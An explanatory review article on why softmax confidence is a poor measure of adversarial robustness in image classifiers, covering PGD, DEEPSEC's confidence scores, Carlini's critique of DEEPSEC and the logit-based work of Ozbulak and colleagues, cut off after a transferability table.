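# Measuring adversarial robustness by softmax confidence: failures and alternatives

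## What do softmax confidence and robustness each measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause a mistake. Softmax confidence is a number between zero and one that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes) assigns to each class, and people usually read it as a probability. Researchers often use confidence to measure robustness, even though confidence is an output at a single input and robustness concerns the model's decisions over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. They rate an attack by how high the model's confidence in a wrong answer became, and a defence by how much confidence the model kept in the right answer.

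### What an attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition: for a natural input $x$ and a distance measure $D$, an input $x'$ is a valid adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that changes within the budget never alter the true class, so a changed picture of a cat still shows a cat and any other answer is an error.

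The budget is hard to interpret without knowing how distance is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common distances for images: $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255. None of these distances matches human perception well, and real attackers need not respect them. Carlini and colleagues defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing proves much less.

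An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the class. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran their targeted attacks with a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Those answers may be labels alone or include the model's confidences. Access changes results considerably. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that a CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks tested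 and more than 64% against black-box attacks, which used adversarial examples made on a different network. Defence papers mostly claim white-box robustness, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an untargeted attack finds adversarial examples for 540 of those 900. The attack success rate is 60%, and the measured robust accuracy is 36%, because 360 images out of the full thousand are still standing. (Conventions vary. Some papers count any change of the model's answer as a success, even when the original answer was already wrong.)

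The attack failed on those 360 images. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a failed attack has two possible explanations: the model is robust at that input, or an adversarial example exists and the attack was too weak to find it. The failure alone doesn't show which is true. So 36% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

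Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true value exactly is NP-hard for these distances, even for single-layer networks. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. In practice, researchers therefore attack the model as hard as they can. The top CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues show had 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. Its developers added one more attack, which lowered accuracy under attack only to 66.56%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found much larger drops in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They designed attacks for each of thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one.

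None of these definitions uses confidence. Whether an input counts as robust depends on the class the model picks, so a wrong answer at 51% confidence counts the same as one at 99.9%.

### From logits to confidence

A neural classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

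Here $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit. Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. The predicted class has the largest $p_k$, and "confidence" means that value unless stated otherwise.

Two further quantities involve the true class $y$. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$ (natural logarithm), which is near zero when the model gives the true class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

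$$m = z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j$$

Leaving ties aside, the model is right exactly when the margin is positive.

The table shows the effect of changing only the temperature $T$ for three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one. The last column gives the margin after dividing the logits by $T$.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
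| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, about 0 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The same model, on the same input, looks nearly certain in the first row and close to guessing in the last, but it predicts the first class in every row. The ratio of any two probabilities is $p_a / p_b = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$, so changing $T$, which is always positive, stretches or shrinks the gap between two logits without changing which is larger. At temperature 1 the first class is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, and at temperature 0.1 about 22,000 times. Temperature also changes the size of the margin, but not its sign.

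As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the top class (if there is only one), and as it rises without limit, the probabilities even out (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that does not change the predicted classes.

Ordinary training can inflate the logits even if nobody sets a temperature by hand. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) observes that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident in the answers it already gives. In one of the paper's networks, trained on CIFAR-100, the loss on unperturbed test images rose during a late stretch of training while the error rate on those images fell from 29% to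 27%.

Confidence is the number a model assigns to a single prediction. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the model is right across many predictions. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct.

### How an attack uses the loss

The best-known white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. Each pixel takes a small step in the direction that raises it. If a step carries a pixel outside the budget, the attack moves that pixel back to the edge. Then the whole cycle repeats, perhaps a thousand times. For an $L_\infty$ budget, one step is

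$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. For a pixel with original value 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the permitted range is 92 to 108. If the pixel stands at 108 and the gradient calls for more brightness, the step gives 110 and the projection returns it to 108.

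Mądry and colleagues tested how thoroughly this procedure explores the neighbourhood of an image. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. The evidence is decent for the networks they studied, but it concerns loss values and covers only attackers who follow gradients. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a handwritten-digit classifier on which a different kind of attack gave an upper bound on robust accuracy over 22% lower than a heavy version of PGD did. People had reason to think this classifier was robust because it had gone through adversarial training, which means it had learned from adversarial examples.

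PGD became so standard that papers sometimes define robust accuracy as accuracy under PGD, which is only an estimate of it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy" to Mądry and colleagues and defines it as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack, but warns that such figures are very sensitive to the attack's settings. Under that definition, a model can have high robust accuracy just because the attack was weak. The stricter definition counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation, so it doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

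### Search signal and reported score

Confidence enters an evaluation at two points, and it is easy to run them together because the same formula often serves at both.

Attacks use confidence to guide their search. PGD increases the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's confidence, so it moves the input in the direction that lowers that confidence fastest. Many black-box attacks also use confidence, estimating a gradient from how the returned values change across slightly different inputs. Only "hard-label" attacks, which use just the predicted class, work without confidence values, and they need many more queries.

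The search for adversarial examples can fail because the signal guiding it is too weak, as in gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. It can also fail when the signal is clear but the attack is maximizing an unsuitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if an attack could find its maximum and still not have an adversarial example. Plain cross-entropy can be inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Suppose an image has two permitted perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other classes 0.35 and 0.25, so the model is right and the loss is 0.92. The second gives the true class 0.45 and the others 0.54 and 0.01, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the input with the higher loss discards the adversarial example. Both kinds of failure cause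 the attack to miss errors, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high.

Confidence after the attack may be the reported score. Mądry and colleagues describe strong adversarial examples as ones that "fool a model with high confidence" while needing only a small perturbation. Carlini and colleagues give one common definition of robustness as the average over inputs of the highest loss reachable within the budget. If the highest reachable loss at an input is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the true class always has more than half the probability, so no permitted perturbation can fool the model there. But an attack may not find the highest loss, so a low measured loss, like a failed attack, does not prove that the model is robust.

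A reported score can mislead even when the search works perfectly. If the second class is the true one in the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0), the model is wrong, and its loss is 1.41 at temperature 1, about 10 at temperature 0.1, and 1.10 at temperature 10. An evaluator who averages losses would conclude that the attack did far more damage to the low-temperature model, though all three versions make the same mistake. On inputs that the models still classify correctly, the low-temperature model instead looks the safest.

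Removing confidence from a robustness score does not remove it from the attacks used to compute that score. RobustBench ranks models by the share of correct decisions, so changing the temperature cannot directly improve a model's score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is computed from softmax confidence, so the other three must find any errors hidden from that loss.

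## Which confidence-based scores are used to rank attacks and defences, and do they rank correctly?

RobustBench counts correct decisions, but many evaluations also report how confident the model was on the attacked images. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences under common conditions, with 16 attacks, 13 defences and 15 measures of how well they work. Five of those measures use softmax confidence, and later papers have adopted them.

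### The five scores

ACAC, ACTC and NTE rate attacks. Each is an average over the $n$ images on which the attack succeeded. For the $i$-th of these, $x'_i$ is the altered image, $y_i$ is its true class, $\hat{y}_i$ is the wrong class the model picked, and $p_k(x'_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$.

Average confidence of the adversarial class (ACAC) is the mean probability of the wrong answer:

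$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\hat{y}_i}(x'_i)$$

A high value is supposed to indicate a strong attack, since the model is then sure of its mistake. Average confidence of the true class (ACTC) is the mean probability left for the right answer:

$$\text{ACTC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{y_i}(x'_i)$$

Here a low value counts as strong, because it suggests that the attack moved the image a long way from its true class. Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) is the mean gap between the wrong class and its nearest rival:

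$$\text{NTE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ p_{\hat{y}_i}(x'_i) - \max_{j \ne \hat{y}_i} p_j(x'_i) \right]$$

A wide gap should mean that the image goes on fooling the model after someone adds a little noise to it.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.70 for dog and 0.20 for fox. It contributes 0.70 to ACAC, 0.10 to ACTC and 0.50 to NTE. With only two classes, ACAC would determine the other two scores, since ACTC would equal 1 − ACAC and NTE would equal 2 × ACAC − 1.

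The remaining scores rate defences. They compare a defended model with the undefended model it came from, on ordinary test images that both models classify correctly. Write $c$ for the number of those images, $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $p^D$ for the defended model's. Classification confidence variance (CCV) is the mean change in the true class's probability, and classification output stability (COS) compares the whole list of probabilities:

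$$\text{CCV} = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \left| p^D_{y_i}(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i) \right| \qquad \text{COS} = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \text{JSD}\left(p(x_i) \,\|\, p^D(x_i)\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. (A high "stability" score therefore means that the defence changed the outputs a lot.)

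Ling and colleagues use CCV and COS to measure the side effects of defences. A defence may leave accuracy unchanged but alter confidences that another program relies on, and a developer might reasonably want to know that. But neither score measures robustness, since an undefended model compared with itself gets zero, the best possible score, on both.

Both scores also change when the predicted classes stay the same. If a "defence" only raises the temperature from 1 to 10, the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0) adds 0.298 to the CCV sum and about 0.055 to the COS sum.

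### Later use of the scores

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) included all five scores among the 23 measures in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*. They credit CCV and COS to DEEPSEC and the other three to other papers. They criticise RobustBench for using accuracy alone, and argue that confidence on adversarial examples "gives further indications of model robustness".

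Confidence scores can capture a useful difference that robust accuracy misses. Two models may misclassify the same number of attacked images, and so have the same measured robust accuracy, but one makes its errors at confidences near 0.99 and the other near 0.5. A user who discards uncertain answers would be better off with the second model, at least until an attacker learns that they are doing so.

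DEEPSEC treats a high NTE as a strength of the attack, whereas Guo, Bao and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the model. NTE depends on both, so if an evaluator changes the attack and the model together, nobody can tell which one changed the score.

Papers on radio-signal classifiers also use these scores. *Classification and Identification of Frequency-Hopping Signals Based on Jacobi Salient Map* (*Sensors*, 2024) reports both ACAC and ACTC. Average confidence in the true class was below 5% under every attack, and below 1% under two attacks that use a saliency map, which identifies the input values that most influence the output. The paper concludes that saliency-map attacks are stronger than gradient-based ones, but this doesn't follow, because a signal is normally misclassified whether confidence in its true class is 4% or 0.5%. *Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Frequency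 Domain Transformation and Channel Awareness* uses the same two averages but calls the misclassification rate the most important property of an attack, which is a safer priority.

More recent work reports similar averages without using DEEPSEC's names for them. *SPOOF* (2025) studies fooling images, which a model assigns to a class although they show nothing from that class. It reports the mean confidence that two attacks reached across 1,000 ImageNet target classes. Confidence is a more natural measure for such images because they have no true class, and an ordinary classifier must still assign them to one of its classes.

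*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports average confidence separately for right and wrong predictions. Its method adds a module that can amplify or attenuate a network's internal signals. Under a PGD attack, mean confidence on wrong answers was 87.23% in amplifying mode and 43.78% in attenuating mode, and the paper presents the lower figure as a gain in reliability. It may well be one, but the average doesn't show how many answers were wrong, so attenuating mode could have produced fewer errors, more errors or the same number.

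### How kappa sets the score

DEEPSEC's own results on CIFAR-10 show how easily a setting of the attack can determine ACAC. One of the platform's attacks is the one that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. It looks for a small change to the image that also makes the following quantity as low as possible, where $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants:

$$\max\left( \max_{j \ne t} z_j - z_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

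Kappa ($\kappa$) is the margin by which the attacker wants the wrong class's logit, $z_t$, to exceed every other logit. Once $z_t$ reaches that margin, the loss term is at its minimum, and pushing the logits further apart does not reduce it. With $\kappa = 0$, $z_t$ only has to equal the highest other logit, while with $\kappa = 20$ it has to be 20 higher.

Ling and colleagues ran the attack at both settings, and ACAC rose from 0.393 to 1.000. The higher figure follows from the softmax formula without any experiment. A lead of 20 makes the wrong class $e^{20}$ times as probable as any other class, which is about 485 million times. With ten classes, its probability is then at least

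$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-20}} \approx 0.99999998$$

On any ten-class model, every image that reaches the lead the attacker demands has a confidence that rounds to 1.000, so the score reflects the lead the attacker chose. The same demand forces NTE up to nearly 1.

Ling and colleagues found that high NTE went with low survival under image compression for this attack, the opposite of what we would expect if NTE estimated tolerance to noise. One likely reason is that NTE is a gap in probability at a single point, while how far an image can change before the gap closes also depends on how quickly the probabilities change along the way. A lead of 20 logits, which gives plenty of protection where the logits change slowly, gives very little where they change fast.

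In DEEPSEC's results, attacks with higher ACAC (average confidence of the adversarial class) mostly produced images that better survived blurring and compression. This makes sense on a fixed model, because an image that has only just crossed into the wrong class can easily be pushed back. ACAC therefore gives some indication of how durable an attack's successful images are.

Ling and colleagues themselves warn against comparing ACAC across unlike attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack at $\kappa = 0$ searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so its adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary and have a low ACAC by design. PGD keeps raising the loss until it has used all its steps, even if the model misclassified the input much earlier. A higher ACAC for PGD may reflect only this difference in when the two attacks stop.

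### Averages over successes only

ACAC can also rank a less successful attack higher even when nobody adjusts kappa. Suppose two attacks each get 100 images that a two-class model classifies correctly. Attack A fools the model on one image, at a confidence of 1.00. Attack B fools it on all 100, each time at 0.60.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 100 | 1 | 100 |
| ACAC (higher counts as stronger) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
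| ACTC (lower counts as stronger) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| NTE (higher counts as stronger) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Images still classified correctly | 99 | 0 |

All three scores rank attack A first. Each score is an average over only the images where the attack succeeds, so the number of successes affects the score only through which images are included.

An attack can even rank lower after it improves. Suppose an attack fools the model on 40 images at an average confidence of 0.95, and a revised version fools the model on the same 40 at the same confidence, plus 40 harder ones at an average of 0.55. ACAC drops from 0.95 to 0.75, although the revised attack fools the model on twice as many images.

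ACAC also misranks defences if an evaluator treats it as a property of the model. A defence that fails on one image in 100, at full confidence, looks worse than one that fails on every image at 0.60 confidence.

### Averages of the loss

An evaluator could avoid this by averaging over all attacked images, including those on which the attack failed. The usual choice is the mean cross-entropy loss, which can also produce the wrong ranking. Take two classes again, four attacked images, and two models:

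| | True-class probabilities under attack | Mean probability | Mean loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.45 | 2.11 | 1 of 4 |
| Model B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |

The attack did far more damage to model A than to model B when measured by mean loss, but model A still classifies three of the four images correctly and model B gets none right. The reversal comes from a single image, for which model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.001. The loss on that image is 6.91, more than four-fifths of model A's total, and the loss on any one image has no upper limit.

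Averaging the true-class probability instead of its logarithm removes the term that grows without bound, but it still doesn't separate the two models. Both have a mean of 0.45, although one has a measured robust accuracy of 75% and the other 0%.

A very low mean loss does limit the number of errors. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so the share of errors on the attacked images can't exceed the mean loss divided by $\log 2$. A mean loss of 0.07 would cap the errors at about 10%. For models A and B the cap is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the errors at all.

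### Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, urged readers to disregard DEEPSEC's main results on defences, except as evidence about transferability. His objections are about how the platform ran its attacks and averaged their success rates. He doesn't discuss ACAC, ACTC or NTE, but some of his objections also apply to confidence scores.

One objection to DEEPSEC is that it averages accuracy over attacks. It singled out a defence called NAT on CIFAR-10 because NAT had the highest average. A real attacker doesn't pick an attack at random, so a defence should be judged by its accuracy under the most effective attack. Carlini notes that earlier work had found NAT less accurate under attack than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

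The averages also mixed attacks with different distance measures. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC means that an attacker who picks a distance measure at random ($L_\infty$ with 50% probability, $L_2$ with 45% and $L_0$ with 5%), and then a random attack of that type, fails 60% of the time. Averaging ACAC over the same attacks would give a number just as hard to interpret.

His comparison of the attacks LLC and ILLC comes closest to the problem with ACAC. LLC takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many. DEEPSEC first ran each attack on an undefended model, kept only the images that fooled it, and then tested them on the defended models. Against one adversarially trained model, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC only 16.3%, so LLC looked like the better attack.

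But LLC had fooled the undefended model on just 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. LLC therefore had about 52 successes against the defended model and ILLC had 163, and nobody tested LLC's other 866 images on the defended model. This comparison has the same fault as the ACAC example above, because an attack that rarely succeeds is scored only on a small, favourable selection of images.

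Carlini's most basic criticism of DEEPSEC as a whole is that it made its adversarial examples on undefended models and then ran them on defended ones. This tests only whether the examples transfer, although DEEPSEC described its tests as white-box. Any wrong-class confidence measured this way on a defended model would have the same defect, because a low value could mean only that the attack was aimed at a different model. The criticism does not apply to CCV and COS, because they use ordinary images.

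Several of his other points are about the quality of the experiments, and they affect every score that anyone computes from the attacks:

- DEEPSEC reported that FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, fooled its handwritten-digit model on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3. Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model.
- He ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got success rates with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, but the paper has no error bars. Many of its comparisons between attacks may therefore be noise.
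- Some $L_\infty$ budgets were as high as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image solid grey.
- In one table, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2, even though the larger budget allows everything that the smaller one does.

Ling and colleagues write that they chose one detection threshold per detection method in DEEPSEC. People sometimes object that DEEPSEC chose a separate threshold for each attack, which would let the defender know in advance which attack was coming. This objection comes from an unfinished draft on Carlini's website and isn't in his finished critique. The sentence the draft quotes as evidence is about bringing different detectors to a similar false-alarm rate, and it doesn't mention tuning by attack.

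### Does confidence at least correlate with robustness?

A score can fail in constructed examples and still be fairly useful in practice. If robust models tended to show a recognizable pattern of confidence, an evaluator might use it as a rough indicator of robustness.

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with conventionally trained models of the same architectures. They classed a model as robust if it had high accuracy under AutoAttack, so their measure of robustness did not depend on confidence. They recorded each model's average confidence in its right and wrong answers on unaltered images, on images attacked with PGD, and on images from a black-box attack called Squares, which makes random changes until the model's answer flips.

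The robust models were generally less confident than the conventional ones, even on unaltered images. Under PGD, the conventional CIFAR-10 models were often more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This difference seems reliable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some robust models had extra training data that their conventional counterparts lacked.

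Four models broke the pattern. All four were much less confident than the rest, but only two were robust. They came from only two designs, one that normalizes the network's features and last-layer weights and one that combines three networks. Both designs had low confidence with or without adversarial training. Ranking the models from least to most confident would have put two non-robust models near the top.

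CCV penalises changes from the original model's confidences, so a defence that does nothing gets the best possible score. If robust models tend to be less confident on ordinary images, CCV will often penalise adversarial training heavily.

Grabinski and colleagues' calibration figures are harder to use. They report an average expected calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping predictions by confidence) of 0.67 for conventional CIFAR-10 models on unaltered images, against 0.19 for robust ones. A model that is mostly right and mostly confident can't have an error as high as 0.67. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, measured 0.043 for a conventional ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, so the 0.67 probably comes from a different calculation. Grabinski and colleagues also caution that the error is hard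 to interpret for any model with less than 50% accuracy, which usually includes conventional models under attack.

Guo, Tao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between margin and adversarial robustness, but they measured it across images rather than across models. For each CIFAR-10 image, they compared the gap between the two largest logits with the smallest perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change the model's answer. This gap equals the margin defined earlier whenever the model is right. Images with wider gaps tended to need larger perturbations. The attack may have missed smaller perturbations, so the measured sizes are only upper bounds on the model's robustness at each image.

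A correlation of 0.68 is substantial, but it explains less than half of the variance in perturbation size ($0.68^2 \approx 0.46$). If margin and perturbation size were jointly normal, using the margin to pick the more robust of two random images would give the wrong answer about 26% of the time.

The figure is no help at all in comparing two models. Suppose each model has three test images:

| | Margins | Smallest perturbations that fool the model |
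|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2, 4, 6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Model D | 1, 2, 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |

The correlation is 1 within each model. Yet model D's margins are half as large as model C's, and it withstands perturbations twice as large. Multiplying all of a model's margins by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can't be used to tell whether two models' margins are on the same scale.

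Higher confidence usually goes with a better chance of being right on ordinary data, but this correlation can also reverse under attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether confidence could separate unaltered images from PGD-attacked ones on 14 models. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unaltered image has higher confidence than a random attacked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had the higher confidence about 98% of the time. An evaluator who treated very high confidence as a warning would still miss attacks with kappa set to zero, which produce low-confidence errors.

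## Does high confidence mark a strong adversarial example?

ACAC rates an attack by averaging the model's confidence in the wrong answers the attack causes. Researchers also use confidence to sort individual adversarial examples, calling an example strong if the model is confident in its wrong answer and weak if its confidence is low. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argue that this practice is unreliable because confidence can't separate examples once it has reached 1, and because an attacker can make a strong example produce low confidence.

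The practice affects which examples researchers test. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the usual procedure on a conference poster. A researcher makes an adversarial example on model A and checks model A's confidence in the intended wrong class. The researcher discards the example if the confidence is low and tries it on model B if the confidence is high. If it fools model B too, the researcher uses it to evaluate a new defence. This procedure discards low-confidence examples that would have fooled model B.

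### Confidence stops at 1 while the logits keep rising

Many attacks can keep altering an image long after the model has misclassified it. Ozbulak and colleagues started with a photograph of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 network recognized with 0.99 confidence, and altered it until the network classified it as a radio with confidence 1. As they continued, three versions of the image reached top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, all with confidence 1. They call such images over-optimised. On the same network, the highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23.

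A lemma in the paper explains the constant confidence: once rounding has turned the top output into exactly 1, raising the top logit further can't change it. With two classes, if the top logit leads the other by $g$, then

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

In exact arithmetic the confidence never reaches 1, but a computer stores a limited number of digits. In single precision (32 bits), adding anything smaller than $2^{-24}$ to 1 gives 1, and $e^{-g}$ drops below $2^{-24}$ at a lead $g$ of about 17. In double precision (64 bits), the limit is $2^{-53}$, reached at a lead of about 37. A model with 1,000 classes may need a larger lead, up to about 24 in single precision, because the other 999 classes can each have a little probability.

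The proof assumes that numbers near zero are rounded as coarsely as numbers near one, which is true of a printed table but not of floating-point numbers. Single precision can represent probabilities far smaller than $2^{-24}$. The runner-up's probability, roughly $e^{-g}$, therefore still shows the size of the lead after the top probability has rounded to 1, and it rounds to zero only when the lead reaches roughly 100. The full list of probabilities can thus be used to measure larger leads than the top probability alone, but not leads as large as 4,000.

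### Two logits raised together

An attacker can also keep confidence low on purpose. Instead of raising one wrong class's logit, the attack raises two, and pushes harder on whichever is behind. Suppose the two logits reach 400 and 399.6 and all the others stay below 50. The top class's confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

The same two classes would also give a confidence of 0.60 with logits of 0.4 and 0, if every other logit were far lower. If three logits were raised together, the confidence could be just above one third, and with larger groups it could be lower still. Ozbulak and colleagues show this with a picture of an apple, where the top logit rose from one altered version to the next while the confidence fell. They liken the method to Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the two are only loosely similar, because that attack widens the gap between the target's logit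 and the next highest, while this one keeps the gap small.

Such an image is close to a boundary between two wrong classes and may be far from the true class. Among the DEEPSEC scores, ACAC would be 0.60 and NTE about 0.20, both indicating a weak adversarial example. ACTC, which uses the probability left for the true class, would be almost zero, indicating a strong one.

A second lemma in the paper, meant to cover this case, states that if the top logit rises but another class's logit rises by more, the top class's probability doesn't increase. This is false in general. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) used earlier give the first class a probability of 0.665. Raising the first logit by 1 and the third by 1.5 gives (3, 1, 1.5). The third logit rose more, but the first class's probability increases to 0.736 because both classes gained probability from the second. The lemma does hold when the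 two rising classes already have nearly all the probability, as in the paper's examples.

The paper presents both of its cases as consequences of limited decimal precision, but only the over-optimised images depend on rounding. Raising two logits together would disguise an example even on a computer with unlimited digits. So would a still simpler property of softmax, which is that adding the same constant $c$ to every logit changes nothing:

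$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the size of a single logit is hard to interpret too. A developer could add 1,000 to every logit of a network without changing any probability, and every photograph of a fox would then have a top logit above about 900. A logit of 4,000 is therefore large only in comparison with other logits from the same network.

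### Did the logits predict transfer?

Ozbulak and colleagues measured strength without softmax by using transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. They took 2,500 ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. On each network, they made one over-optimised and one two-class example from every image, running each attack for over 500 steps. After every step, they recorded the top logit, its softmax confidence, and whether the image fooled the other two networks.

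They then plotted the average logit and confidence against the share of examples that transferred. For over-optimised examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, confidence jumped to 100% almost at once and stayed there while transfer kept rising. For two-class examples, confidence stayed near 60%. The results were similar for the other pairs of networks.

This is good evidence that confidence is uninformative over the course of an attack, since it hardly changes while the image becomes much more transferable. The evidence doesn't directly test the selection procedure on the poster, which would require comparing different images after the same number of steps to see whether the more confident ones transferred more often.

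The evidence in favour of logits is much weaker. The experiment removed every example that hadn't transferred after 500 steps. For each pair of networks, this excluded between 200 and 500 examples and left about 2,000, so transfer reached 100% by construction. Ozbulak and colleagues removed these examples because the attack can get stuck and stop changing the image, but doing so would also have removed any image with an enormous logit that never fooled the second network, which would be evidence against logits.

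The attack also had no perturbation budget; pixels only had to stay between 0 and 255. With more steps, the logit rose and more examples transferred, but the image could also drift further from the original. The larger perturbation alone might explain the extra transfer. The paper says that adding a distance penalty would not change the results for logits and confidence, but it reports no experiment to show this.

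Ozbulak and colleagues concede that logits alone are not enough. When the attack raised the logits of several classes at once, the average logit size dropped quickly, although these examples also transferred. They call for a measure that accounts for both the size of the logits and their distribution over the classes, but leave its design to others.

Transferability has limits of its own as a measure of strength. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made untargeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tried them on a range of other networks, with a budget of 16/255:

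| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 (source) | Fooled VGG-16 | Fooled ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
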